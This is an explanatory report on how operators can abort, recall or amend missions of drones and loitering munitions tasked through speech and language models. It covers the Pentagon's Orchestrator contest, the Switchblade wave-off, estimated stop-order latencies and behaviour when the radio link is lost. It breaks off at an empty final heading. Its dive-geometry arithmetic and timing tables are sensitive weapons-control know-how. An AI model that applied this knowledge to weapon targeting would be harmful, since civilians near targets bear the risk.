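# Aborting, recalling and amending missions of language-tasked weapons after launch

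## Weapons that take their orders in plain language

A language-tasked weapon is a weapon, or an armed uncrewed vehicle, whose operator sets its mission in ordinary sentences, spoken or typed. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, turns those sentences into machine instructions. The most likely candidates are small drones and loitering munitions, which are expendable armed aircraft that can wait over an area before diving on a target. Most drones today need at least one trained person each to steer them. Language tasking is attractive because one soldier without special training could direct a whole group, with hands and eyes free for other things.

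People also use sentences to cancel orders. A commander who has sent drones to attack a bridge may learn that civilians are crossing it, and the law of war can then oblige the commander to cancel the attack. A commander who gave the order through a microphone will naturally say "stop" into the same microphone. Even if the drones attack well when told to, that doesn't show whether they will stop when told to. No armed force or manufacturer appears to have published a test of a spoken abort on a real weapon, so most of the evidence comes from robots, software agents and the way people talk over radios.

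### The Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a prize contest worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon drone office, are partners in the contest. An orchestrator is software that turns a commander's stated intent into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. According to DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the intent may arrive by voice, text or touch, and the software should work with any make of vehicle. Contestants go through "sprints" of rising difficulty and are eliminated if they fail one.

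Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* includes parts of the guidance for bidders, with sample orders such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". In a longer one, the vehicles must hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* includes another of DIU's examples, an order to shadow a vessel at twenty kilometres while staying off its radar. These orders start something or set a condition for later, but none of them takes back an earlier order.

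Neither DIU's announcement nor the passages of the guidance that Breaking Defense printed mention abort, override or recall. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at the time, did ask that the human always understand what the system is doing and why, but an operator can understand an attack without being able to stop it. Two requirements come closer to providing that control. Swarms must stay within limits that the operator sets, according to NextGen Defense's summary, and the software must show operators realistically whether it can reach its vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control". The second bears directly on stop orders, since an operator who wrongly believes the drones are receiving commands has no reason to try anything else. The challenge could easily still include an abort requirement, because the guidance is detailed and the press printed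 only a few lines of it.

*OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report that ran in the Los Angeles Times, describes the last stage of the contest as "launch to termination". The Decoder, which counts five phases, takes the final one to mean engaging targets, so "termination" presumably refers to how an attack ends rather than a way to end one early.

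According to the same Bloomberg report, OpenAI's name appeared on at least two of the successful bids. Two unnamed people said its technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or authorise targets. An OpenAI spokesperson called the involvement cursory and said two partners had chosen to build the company's open-source model into their bids. In one of these bids, the contractor Applied Intuition supplies the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation the integration, and Noda AI the orchestration software that controls the drones. A diagram in the bid shows OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machine.

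People familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that some defence officials want to limit generative AI to translation. That limit is sensible if the worry is a chatbot choosing targets, but it does much less to help an operator call off an attack. A model that translates every spoken command also translates "stop". If it gets that word wrong, the drones never receive the order unless the designers have given the operator another way to send it.

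Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were competing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). The contest was supposed to take six months, but on 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) announced progress without naming any winners. It will publish results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators have tested entries live and looked at operator workload and at how many kinds of vehicle each entry could integrate, but it does not list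 stopping a mission among the criteria.

### The Fury demonstration

Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, has shown a system closer to a complete weapon. On 18 February 2026 it issued a press release and a video of its Fury Orchestrator, filmed in Central California (Scout AI, 2026). The order was to destroy a blue truck about 500 metres east of an airfield, then confirm.

According to Scout AI, Fury drew up a plan and submitted it to the commander for approval. It then assigned tasks to a ground vehicle and several drones and adjusted the tasks as conditions changed. One drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the others, and the mission ended with a damage assessment. The company says it used real hardware and that nobody scripted the vehicles or drove them by hand.

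Press accounts add some secondhand detail. NextGen Defense, working from the company's footage, describes several ground vehicles, while the company's release describes one. TechSpot, retelling a WIRED report, says a planning model of more than 100 billion parameters delegated the mission to models of about 10 billion on the ground vehicle and the drones. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Within minutes the ground vehicle had reached its waypoint and released its drones. Seconds later one drone received "computational clearance" to detonate its charge on impact. The truck was an unarmed test target. It's unclear whether the operator spoke or typed, because NextGen Defense mentions voice commands while TechSpot says a phrase was "entered" into the system.

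TechSpot reports that the strike happened without human intervention in real time, while Scout AI says that Fury keeps an operator "in the loop for supervision". Both accounts can be true, because the commander approved a plan before anything moved and software gave the final go-ahead. Scout AI does not say what a supervisor could do after approving the plan and then having second thoughts. By TechSpot's timings, the supervisor would have had a few minutes to act, and only seconds once the drones were on their way to the truck.

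### From the operator's mouth to the warhead

An academic design is more useful than a press release for understanding the inner workings. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, open-source software through which many different language models can fly a drone. The drones carry no weapons and the operators type their commands, so DroneServer covers only steps 3 to 6 of the path below. A voice-tasked weapon would need all seven steps.

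1. Speech. The operator says the order into a microphone.
2. Transcript. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. A misheard word goes on to the next step as if the operator had said it.
3. Language model. A host program sends the text to the model together with descriptions of 98 "tools", each a function such as taking off or flying to a point. The model replies with requests to use some of them. It can ask for things and do nothing else.
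4. Task list. The requests are now structured tasks, and a server checks each one before anything reaches the aircraft. It refuses a flight outside the permitted zone, for instance. Critical commands need a confirmation first, and a small class of emergency commands skips that.
5. Radio message. The server rewrites each accepted task as a command in MAVLink, the standard protocol of open-source drones, and the aircraft sends back an acknowledgement.
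6. Vehicle software. The autopilot on board carries out the command. It also keeps the aircraft stable, hundreds of times a second, with no help from the model.
7. Warhead. On an armed vehicle the charge goes off, and no later order matters.

This path from the microphone to the vehicle is the language channel. A spoken stop order has to get through steps 1 to 6 before the attack order reaches step 7. A dedicated abort, a control with one fixed meaning that no language model has to interpret, can start at step 5. Some loitering munitions have such a control, called a wave-off, which breaks off an attack and lets the munition fly on.

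DroneServer does have a tool to pause, resume or abort a long mission, but under language control the model must select it. For long missions, the server uploads the whole route to the autopilot, and the aircraft then flies it without further instructions. In one test, a 37.8-minute mission run by a fixed script, with no model involved, survived a four-minute disconnection. If the radio link to the aircraft itself fails, the autopilot falls back on its own settings, such as circling or flying home. A survey flight needs this persistence, but in an armed drone it would mean that an attack goes ahead when nobody can reach the aircraft.

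The results are a first hint that starting a mission and supervising one are different skills. Over more than 1,000 simulated flights, eight of eleven models completed at least 90% of the benchmark's six flying missions. But when a model had to supervise the 37.8-minute mission, six of nine scored trials failed. Ramos Silva and Burke attribute some of the study's failures to their own tools, which reported on one leg of a route in words that could have described the whole mission, so the failure rate is not a fixed limit on what models can do. Still, stopping an attack requires knowing which vehicles are in the air and what each is doing, and their system was weakest at tracking this.

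### Where the model sits

Steps 3 and 4 can happen on the ground or on the aircraft. DroneServer does them on the ground, with the model in a company's cloud or on a local computer, and sends the aircraft only a short coded command. The model has interpreted the sentence, rightly or wrongly, before the command is sent, so an operator could in principle read the result first.

Fury seems to work differently. Scout AI writes that the orchestrator tasks each vehicle in natural language, and TechSpot reports that every vehicle carries a model. Scout AI also mentions structured instructions in each vehicle's own format, so it isn't certain where the language is converted to code. In a design like this, the link carries sentences and the model on the vehicle interprets them, so an acknowledgement would prove only that the words arrived. A stop order might also have to be interpreted correctly twice,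 first by the orchestrator and then by the model on the vehicle.

If the link is lost, a drone that holds only coded commands continues with its last plan or falls back on its autopilot settings. A drone with a model on board may keep replanning, based on an order that the commander may already want to withdraw.

Weight and power demands make it harder to run the model on the aircraft. Of 22 earlier systems that Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed, only one ran its model on board in flight. They cite another design, built for onboard computing, in which a 14-billion-parameter model produced five or six tokens (word fragments) a second while drawing up to 220 watts. At that speed, a twenty-token reply takes three or four seconds. The Pentagon still wants the option of running the model on board, and DIU told bidders that the orchestrator may eventually have to run on local hardware without cloud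 support.

### Four ways to change a mission

"Call it off" can mean several things. Suppose an operator has four drones in the air, 1 and 2 sent to destroy a bridge and 3 and 4 to destroy a truck. The numbers are realistic. Breaking Defense describes a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026 in which a single operator designated the targets, and one lead drone and three expendable ones then struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously.

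An abort stops the attack but does not specify where the drones go next. A recall ends the mission and brings the drones back or sends them to a safe place. An amendment changes the target, area, timing or limits of a mission that continues. A partial countermand cancels one part of the mission and leaves the rest in force.

| Kind of order | What the operator says | Drones 1 and 2 (bridge) | Drones 3 and 4 (truck) |
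|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | "Abort, all drones" | Break off | Break off |
| Recall | "All drones, come home" | Break off and return | Break off and return |
| Amendment | "Wait ten minutes before you hit the truck" | Attack as planned | Attack ten minutes later |
| Partial countermand | "Leave the bridge, carry on with the truck" | Break off | Attack as planned |

The partial countermand seems the hardest order for software to get right. With an abort or a recall, a system that is unsure can obey by stopping everything. But if a commander cancels only the strike on a bridge, a system that stops everything disobeys the order to continue the rest of the mission, and one that carries on with everything destroys the bridge.

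The sentence is also ambiguous. "Leave" can mean "spare" or "fly away from". It doesn't specify whether drones 1 and 2 should wait, go home or join the attack on the truck, and a model that interprets "carry on with the truck" as addressed to all four drones will send all four. A human crew would probably ask. As Breaking Defense understands it, the Orchestrator project is meant to produce software that adapts its plan without pausing to ask for new instructions, which is reasonable under jamming but risky when the new instruction is to stop.

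## Dedicated abort and wave-off on loitering munitions

Soldiers could call off some weapons in mid-air years before anyone proposed giving weapons orders in plain language. The best-known example is the Switchblade, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment that US troops first took into the field in 2012. The Switchblade 300 fits in a backpack and carries a small charge for attacking people and unprotected equipment, while the larger Switchblade 600 carries a warhead for attacking armoured vehicles. Both have a wave-off, which lets the operator call off an attack after launch.

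### How a wave-off works

After launch, the operator watches live video from the munition's camera but does not steer by hand. Steve Gitlin, AeroVironment's marketing chief, explained that the operator indicates what to look at, and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there and keeps it on the target (quoted in Bode and Watts, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, 2023). On current models, the operator selects what to look at by tapping on a tablet.

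After the operator chooses a target, a person must complete an arming sequence that also confirms the target, according to AeroVironment's October 2020 press release introducing the Switchblade 600. The munition then dives. The company gives top speeds of 100 mph (about 160 km/h) for the Switchblade 300 and 115 mph (185 km/h) for the 600. The camera on the newest 300 can turn to the left, so the operator can keep the target in view while the munition circles it and turns in to attack, according to the company's product catalogue (AeroVironment (2025)). This matters for aborting an attack as well as for hitting the target, because an operator who loses sight of the target cannot see any new reason to abort.

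An operator may need to call off a strike because a civilian walks into view or the supposed tank turns out to be a school bus, to take two examples from Popular Science's *Everything to know about Switchblades, the attack drones the US gave Ukraine*. The operator sends the wave-off command over the radio link, and the munition breaks off its dive. The operator can then recommit it, either to the same target or to another one. AeroVironment claims that operators can do this several times in one flight. The battery limits flight time to a little over 20 minutes for the Switchblade 300 and a little over 40 for the 600.

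Because a wave-off starts out as a radio message, it needs only a working link and a working autopilot.

The Harop, from Israel Aerospace Industries, does the same on a larger scale. It weighs 135 kg and can stay airborne for nine hours, according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023). The operator picks a target on the video, and the Harop tracks it and dives. The operator can abort and attack again with the same munition. A commander who waves off a Harop early in its flight may have hours to reconsider, compared with minutes at best for a Switchblade 300.

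Manufacturers also use "abort" for a weapon breaking off its own attack when it loses the target's signal. The Harpy, an older relative of the Harop, hunts for radars and has no camera. If the radar it is diving on switches off, the Harpy goes back to circling. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang reportedly does this too, and its makers have told the press that it can then loiter for another 500 kilometres in case the signal returns. The enemy's radar crew triggers this kind of abort, so the commander who launched the weapon cannot use it to change the order.

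### Breaking off, disarming and coming back

An operator who calls off an attack may want three separate things, though brochures tend to present the wave-off as one feature. Breaking off the attack keeps the munition away from the target. Disarming the warhead prevents a later explosion wherever the munition comes down. Recovery returns the munition to people who can reuse it or take it apart. A munition that can do one of these cannot necessarily do the others.

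AeroVironment's claims are almost entirely about breaking off an attack. Its press release describes how the operator arms a Switchblade but not how it is disarmed, so it's unclear whether the warhead stays live while a waved-off Switchblade circles. The wave-off can't disable the warhead permanently, since the operator may recommit a minute later, but it might return the warhead to a safe state between attacks.

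Accounts differ on whether a Switchblade can be recovered after launch. Popular Science reports that operators can call it off and then recover it, and adds that the 600's brochure mentions a rechargeable battery. The battery is weak evidence of recovery, because soldiers could want to recharge it before launch. *AeroVironment Switchblade* (2024), an entry in an online directory of American rockets and missiles, describes the munition as non-recoverable. If no target turns up before the battery runs down, the remaining option is to destroy it in flight. AeroVironment's own catalogue lists a recovery method, such as a skid landing, for reconnaissance drones such as the Puma, but none for any Switchblade. Most likely, a Switchblade cannot be recovered even if the operator calls off the attack.

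The Hero-120, a 12 kg munition with an hour's endurance made by the Israeli company UVision, seems to be more flexible. UVision claims that after an abort it can go back to loitering, attack again or return to a recovery area. Watts and Bode don't say how it lands or what state its warhead is in on landing. They also describe the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, which operators can program to ditch in a chosen area if it can't find its target. Ditching may leave explosives in that area.

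| Munition | What stops the attack | What the munition can do next | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 and 600 | The operator | Circle, then attack on a new command | Probably none |
| Harop | The operator | Attack again on a new command | None listed by Watts and Bode |
| Hero-120 | The operator | Circle, attack again or leave | Yes, according to UVision |
| Harpy | Loss of the radar signal | Circle and resume the search | None listed; the Harpy NG can ditch |

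These differences limit which orders a munition can carry out, however accurately software recognizes and interprets them. "Come home" is one of the first things a worried operator might say, but a Switchblade has no way to land. An interface that accepted the order without a warning would leave the operator believing that the aircraft could return.

### "At any time"

In its 2020 press release, AeroVironment claims that operators can cancel an attack "within seconds of impact" and that, with the 600, they can "abort the mission at any time". Seapower, an American naval magazine, repeated the "at any time" claim that month without adding evidence.

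"At any time" can't be literally true of a dive, because the munition needs room to pull up. The room it needs depends on its speed, its dive angle and how tightly it can turn. For a rough estimate, we can assume that a Switchblade 300 is diving at 45 degrees at its top speed of 44.7 metres per second, and that it can turn with an acceleration of twice gravity, or 19.6 metres per second squared. The turning figure is invented, because AeroVironment doesn't give one.

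- The radius of the pull-out is the speed squared divided by the acceleration: 44.7² ÷ 19.6 ≈ 102 metres.
- The height lost before the munition levels out is the radius times (1 − cos 45°), or about 30 metres.
- On a 45-degree slope, 30 metres of height is about 42 metres of flight, which takes just under one second.

On these assumptions, the munition must start to turn about a second before impact, and the operator must see the problem, react and get a command through before then. The cut-off time is the latest moment at which an operator can give a stop order and still prevent the impact. *AeroVironment Switchblade* gives a cut-off of a few seconds before impact for the Switchblade 300, which fits this arithmetic well.

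However, that entry is only partly independent. Its sources include AeroVironment's website and Wikipedia, and it cites no test. Some of its data is also imprecise. It lists the 300's warhead at 1.8 kg, which is more than the 1.68 kg AeroVironment gives for the whole munition. "A few seconds" is therefore plausible, but it can't be treated as a measured figure.

In three seconds, a Switchblade 300 travels about 130 metres and a Switchblade 600 about 150. A person on foot covers about four metres in that time, enough to step out of a doorway beside the target after the operator can no longer intervene.

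Other manufacturers make similar claims without giving a number. The European company MBDA advertised that operators of its Fire Shadow munition could divert it "at the last moment" if non-combatants appeared. Israel Aerospace Industries' Mini Harpy can attack autonomously or with a human in the loop, and the company claims control "up to the last moment" only for the human-in-the-loop mode.

The Switchblade family has a similar exception. AeroVironment offers a "Radio Silent" mode on one of its anti-armour versions, in which the munition needs no control link before or after launch, and a "Bomb-on-Coordinate" mode, which commits the munition to a location without communications. These modes are useful where an enemy is jamming the radio. The same page advertises the patented wave-off, but an operator who cuts the link gives up the wave-off for as long as the link stays down.

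### Someone has to be watching

According to Popular Science, waving off a missile after launch depends on an operator who is able and willing to watch its video feed to the end. The magazine doubts that this happens reliably in battle. Because a Switchblade's flight is so short, the magazine compares its operator to someone who fires an anti-aircraft missile and trusts its guidance to hit the right target.

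A wave-off relies on the operator watching the video, which conflicts with the case for language tasking, partly that it frees the operator's hands and eyes. Watching is also harder with several drones, since one person can follow one dive closely but probably not four. In the Pentagon's experiment of January 2026, three drones under a single operator struck their targets almost simultaneously. A separate wave-off for each drone would have been little use to that operator without help in noticing if one of the attacks was going wrong.

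### What the catalogue of 24 munitions found

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, compiled the widest public survey of these functions. Their catalogue covers 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states, and at least 16 states have acquired at least one of them. For each munition, they recorded what manufacturers, defence ministries and the press had published about its automation and the operator's role in an attack.

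Manufacturers or other sources say that most of the 24 loitering munitions Bode and Watts studied have an abort or wave-off. Most manufacturers also advertise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each target. All 24 appear to have some automated navigation, and at least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that many of the munitions have a latent ability to find and strike targets without further human action, even where the manufacturer requires approval. They worry that control over individual attacks may become "more nominal than meaningful", and they want states to keep direct, real-time human assessment of each target.

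The finding about aborts is weaker than it first looks because the count doesn't separate declining to authorise an attack from breaking off a dive after authorisation, which is harder. Bode and Watts describe the abort function as a way to stop a strike if conditions change between the detection of a target and the authorisation of the strike. By that definition, an operator who declines to authorise an attack has aborted it. Some entries in the catalogue, such as the Hero-120's, do describe a new attack after an abort, but others give less detail. The entry for Russia's Lancet-3, used heavily in Ukraine, describes live video and manual control but no abort.

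A majority of designs also may not be a majority of weapons, because the catalogue counts each design once, however many exist. It includes some designs that never entered service, such as Fire Shadow, which Britain cancelled at a loss of £95 million. It leaves out Iran's Shahed-136, partly for lack of data and partly because it may not count as a loitering munition. Russia had reportedly ordered at least 2,400 Shahed-136s by the time of the report, and analysts say the weapon flies to coordinates loaded in advance.

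Watts and Bode acknowledge that they neither used the weapons nor watched any tests, and they call their entries indicative. Manufacturers have reasons to emphasize autonomy to customers and downplay it at the United Nations. The rules of engagement, which determine whether an operator must watch each attack to the end, are mostly secret. An advertised wave-off is good evidence that the manufacturer thinks customers want one, but much weaker evidence that the function works in combat or that armies train people to use it.

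Reports of trials provide little information about aborts, because they tend to focus on hits. After a demonstration of Fire Shadow in May 2011, MBDA announced that the operator had selected and successfully engaged a representative target. UVision reported that the US Marine Corps chose the Hero-120 in 2021 after rigorous demonstrations, tests and evaluation by users. A version for special forces went through trials with more than a dozen munitions. None of these announcements, as Watts and Bode retell them, mentions an abort.

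Combat footage has a similar slant. In May 2022 Ukraine's military released a video of a Switchblade attack on a Russian tank crew. An army has much more reason to publish a strike like that than a wave-off, so published footage is a poor guide to how often operators wave munitions off or how often the command works.

### A termination requirement for cheap drones

A more recent American document explicitly calls for a stop function. On 1 April 2026, the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which seeks small attack drones in very large numbers, published a *Lethality Prize Challenge* for companies that make warheads to fit them. Each company had to explain how it could produce about 60,000 units by August 2026 and 150,000 by August 2027.

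The challenge sets minimum requirements for each payload. The payload must have a visible indicator that shows whether it is safe or armed, and a timer that keeps it safe until the drone is clear of the people who launched it. It must arm on command and explode on impact or on command. It also needs "mission termination or sterilization logic". In munitions engineering, sterilising a warhead usually means permanently disabling its firing mechanism.

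This requirement covers the warhead and its safety device, not the aircraft. A payload could meet it even if the drone still flew into the target with a dead warhead. Unlike a wave-off, disabling the warhead doesn't require room for the drone to pull up, so an operator could in principle prevent the explosion later in the dive, limited only by the radio link and the electronics. But the drone would still hit at full speed, and because sterilisation is permanent, the operator couldn't recommit.

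The "or" in this wording lets a company choose between termination and sterilisation, and the programme defines neither. "Mission termination" could mean detonating the drone in empty air. "Logic" could mean a timer that acts when a mission runs too long, with no button for the operator. The list requires arming on command but not disarming on command. A company could probably satisfy it without giving an operator any way to change their mind.

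Companies must also supply training payloads that use the same safety device as the live ones and simulate its behaviour without the explosion, so soldiers could practise stopping an attack if the device supports it. The government's safety review covers the payload together with its drone, so reviewers can ask what the aircraft does after the warhead shuts down.

### One command, one meaning

The advantage of a dedicated abort is that designers fix its meaning before launch. One control sends one message, which starts one stored routine. The result doesn't depend on the operator's accent, what the operator said a minute earlier or which of several drones a sentence seems to refer to. Engineers can test the routine thousands of times and know that the next press will start the same one. The emergency-stop button on a factory machine works on the same principle.

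The drawback is that an operator can express almost nothing with a wave-off control. It can't convey "wait ten minutes", "not while the bus is there" or "anything except the bridge". This hardly matters with a single Switchblade, because the operator keeps track of the condition and no machine has to process it. The operator waves the munition off, watches the bus leave and recommits.

With several drones, the operator has to translate the decision into commands for particular aircraft. In the earlier example of the bridge and the truck, an operator who wants to spare the bridge can wave off drones 1 and 2 and leave the others alone, if the screen clearly shows which drone is going where. Two button presses then replace a fairly difficult sentence. With forty drones, this becomes slow, and the operator will be strongly tempted to say the sentence instead.

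A wave-off stops one aircraft's attack, but it doesn't remove "destroy the bridge" from the task list of an orchestrator directing several drones. Software that redirects vehicles as conditions change, as Scout AI's Fury did in its demonstration, might treat the waved-off drone as a failed attempt and send another. To prevent that, designers would have to make the abort cancel the task as well as the dive, and keep every other drone from attacking that target until a person permits another attack.

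## Delay and loss of the radio link

Every stop order takes time to work, and the weapon keeps flying towards its target until it does. If the order takes too long, or the radio link fails before it arrives, the attack goes ahead. Delay is a bigger problem for spoken orders than for button presses because spoken orders have to go through more steps, but a lost link blocks both.

### The time budget

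The time a stop order needs is a sum:

T = noticing + speaking or pressing + speech recognition + model response + transmission + manoeuvre

The cut-off distance from the target is T multiplied by the weapon's speed. If a civilian steps into view when the weapon is closer than that, no order will prevent the impact.

The times in this example are invented. The speed, 50 metres a second, is close to the top speed AeroVironment gives for the Switchblade 600.

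| Step | Spoken order (seconds) | Button (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 1 | 1 |
| Speaking or pressing | 2 | 0.5 |
| Speech recognition | 0.5 | none |
| Model response | 3 | none |
| Transmission | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manoeuvre | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 4 |
| Cut-off at 50 m/s | 450 metres | 200 metres |

Allowing two seconds for the manoeuvre, twice the earlier estimate for a Switchblade 300 pulling out of a dive, leaves some margin for heavier aircraft. The two cut-offs are 250 metres apart, or five seconds of flight, during which an operator can still call off the attack with a button but not by voice.

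### Measured response times

Researchers have now timed several of these steps on drones that take orders in language, but never on a weapon or for a stop order given mid-attack. This report still has to use invented values for noticing, speaking and manoeuvring.

The model's response time is the most disputed part of the delay. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten models fly drones towards cars, chairs and other targets. At each step the model received a camera image and a written instruction and returned one action. The median delay per step in simulation ranged from 0.6 seconds for a model with two billion parameters to 3.5 seconds for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, so the hypothetical three seconds is at the slow end but reasonable.

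Most of the fast models performed poorly. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the slowest, had the highest success rate, at 64%. The model with a 0.6-second delay completed no flights until it was retrained on drone data, after which it completed 31%. On real drones, however, the retrained model did better than the larger models, whose delays made them lose moving targets. A designer who wants a drone to respond quickly to "stop" may therefore have to accept a model that understands other instructions less well.

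Speech recognition takes less time than the example allows. Henry, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users*, recorded pairs of French students, one flying a small drone and the other guiding by voice. Software that first transcribed the speech and then classified the command needed 202 milliseconds. Software that classified the command directly from the sound needed 7 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 106 on an ordinary processor. These times cover only computing, so the two seconds of talking must be added. The direct version also recognizes only six directions and "no command", with no category for "stop".

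Transmission time is harder to estimate. In Ramos Silva and Burke's simulations, a command from a model took a median of 211 milliseconds to reach the drone server, run and report back with one common autopilot, and 377 milliseconds with another. The server's safety checks accounted for about a tenth of a millisecond of this, so removing them would save almost no time. The delay could easily be longer over a battlefield radio link.

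The table below repeats the calculation with 0.2 seconds each for recognition and transmission. The four-drone row uses Park and colleagues' finding that when a single model steered four drones at once, each round of commands from the large models took about 7 seconds.

| How the stop order travels | Total (seconds) | Cut-off at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 3.7 | 185 metres |
| Two-second spoken command, direct classifier, no language model | 5.2 | 260 metres |
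| Spoken sentence, fastest model | 6.0 | 300 metres |
| Spoken sentence, slowest model | 8.9 | 445 metres |
| Spoken sentence, one large model steering four drones | 12.4 | 620 metres |

Much of the delay in a spoken command comes from the time it takes to speak, not from the language model. Even with instant software, the weapon flies 100 metres during a two-second sentence. If the operator shouts one word lasting half a second and a classifier detects it directly, the delay falls to about 3.7 seconds, the same as for the button. But a fixed word with a fixed meaning is in effect a dedicated abort switch operated by voice.

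Henry and colleagues are much more pessimistic about language models. They cite delays of 4 to 8 seconds from earlier work and call this "fundamentally incompatible" with drone flight, since remote piloting needs delays below 100 milliseconds. The 100-millisecond limit seems wrong for a stop order, because the autopilot keeps the aircraft stable while the model works. The 4-to-8-second figure also looks dated for a single decision, given Park and colleagues' measurements.

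It may still be about right for a whole order, because a model often needs to make more than one decision. In DroneServer, a model that first checks which aircraft are flying and then aborts the right one needs two rounds, so a model that takes 3.5 seconds per round takes 7 seconds in total. If the server requires confirmation, the model needs a third round. An order may also have to wait if it arrives while the model is working on something else.

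Splitting the work between models doesn't entirely solve this. Park and colleagues also tried a commander model that wrote instructions for four other models, each flying one drone. The drones then moved 29 times a minute, compared with about 8 under a single large model. But the commander issued new instructions only every few steps or when a drone reported that it had finished. Nobody changed the mission in mid-flight in these tests. A change would presumably have waited for the commander's next turn, then for its answer, and then about two seconds more while each drone's own model responded.

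All these delays are medians, so half of the responses were slower. An operator who relies on a cut-off needs to know how long the slower ones take.

Some language interfaces aren't meant for urgent changes. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a half-tonne cargo aircraft that cruises at about 40 metres a second. The pilot chats with the model until the written plan looks right, then clicks once to plan the route, again to plan the detailed path and a third time to upload it. The aircraft would fly about 360 metres during a nine-second order, and this procedure would almost certainly take longer. To make changes in flight, the pilot can delete or move waypoints by hand on a separate control screen, without the language model.

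### What a drone does when the link fails

When the radio link is down, an order from the operator doesn't reach the drone. What the drone does next depends on its lost-link behaviour, the routine its designers or operators chose before launch for when it stops receiving the operator's signal.

| Lost-link behaviour | What happens to the attack | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It goes ahead | The operator can't change anything |
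| Loiter | It waits for the link to come back | The battery runs down, and then something else has to happen |
| Return | It ends | The drone needs navigation and a way to land, and may bring a live warhead back to its own side |
| Self-destruct | It ends | The explosion happens wherever the drone is |

None of these is safe everywhere. Self-destruction over a city, for example, can endanger people below. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports a similar warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. The drones over Kyiv may have lost their navigation rather than a command link, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a weapon kept away from its target can still do harm.

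Lost-link behaviour also takes time to start. An operator who is content with the attack may send no commands, so a drone cannot detect a lost link from the absence of commands alone. Drones therefore check for a regular signal and treat the link as lost after a set period without one. If that period is three seconds, a weapon moving at 50 metres a second flies another 150 metres before its lost-link behaviour begins.

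A language channel adds a way to lose control of a drone without the drone detecting it. The operator may connect to a model in a company's data centre, the model to a ground server, and the server to the aircraft by radio. In Ramos Silva and Burke's disconnection tests, only the controlling program dropped out. The simulated drone's own link to the server still worked, so nothing triggered a lost-link routine and the drone kept flying its route.

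To prevent this on an armed drone, designers would have to make the regular signal start with the operator and pass through every link in the chain, because a signal that starts at the ground server shows only that the server is on.

### Attacks that finish without a link

Many weapons in Ukraine now use the "continue" option by design. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* retells a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. He describes "target lock", in which the operator marks a target on the video and software on the drone steers to track it. If the video or command link fails, the drone carries on towards the target and hits it.

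Zhluktenko calls this very useful because Ukrainian operators often lose the signal before impact. Russian jamming is one cause, and the design of the drones is another. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, is linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and steep dives and hard manoeuvres can break the connection.

An operator most needs to be able to abort during the dive, which on a drone like the Hornet is also when the link is most likely to fail, even without enemy interference. The operator might still be able to release the lock while the link holds, but after it fails no new order can reach the drone, and it follows the last one it received.

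El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* adds that the tracking covers the last seconds of flight, and that a company called The Fourth Law sells a module that adds this ability to different drone models. This account draws on the same interview, so it doesn't independently confirm the first. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, similarly reports that people still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch to the target. He thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

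Some drones may be able to fly more than the final dive after losing the radio link. Ukraine said that in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to follow a planned route, and their warheads armed automatically when the software detected a target. This is Ukraine's own account of an operation it was keen to advertise. If the account is accurate, the last chance for a person to change the mission of those drones came well before the final dive.

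An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and endanger friendly forces or civilians. In the same article, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software steers by comparing camera images with stored examples, but doesn't understand a situation as an operator would. A drone locked onto a truck can follow it, but can't recognise that the truck has stopped outside a school or that the operator would therefore have called off the attack.

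Zhluktenko says that people remain heavily involved in all the systems now in use, and they do choose the targets. With target lock, however, they can no longer spare a target they have chosen once the link fails.

### Why neither side can be certain

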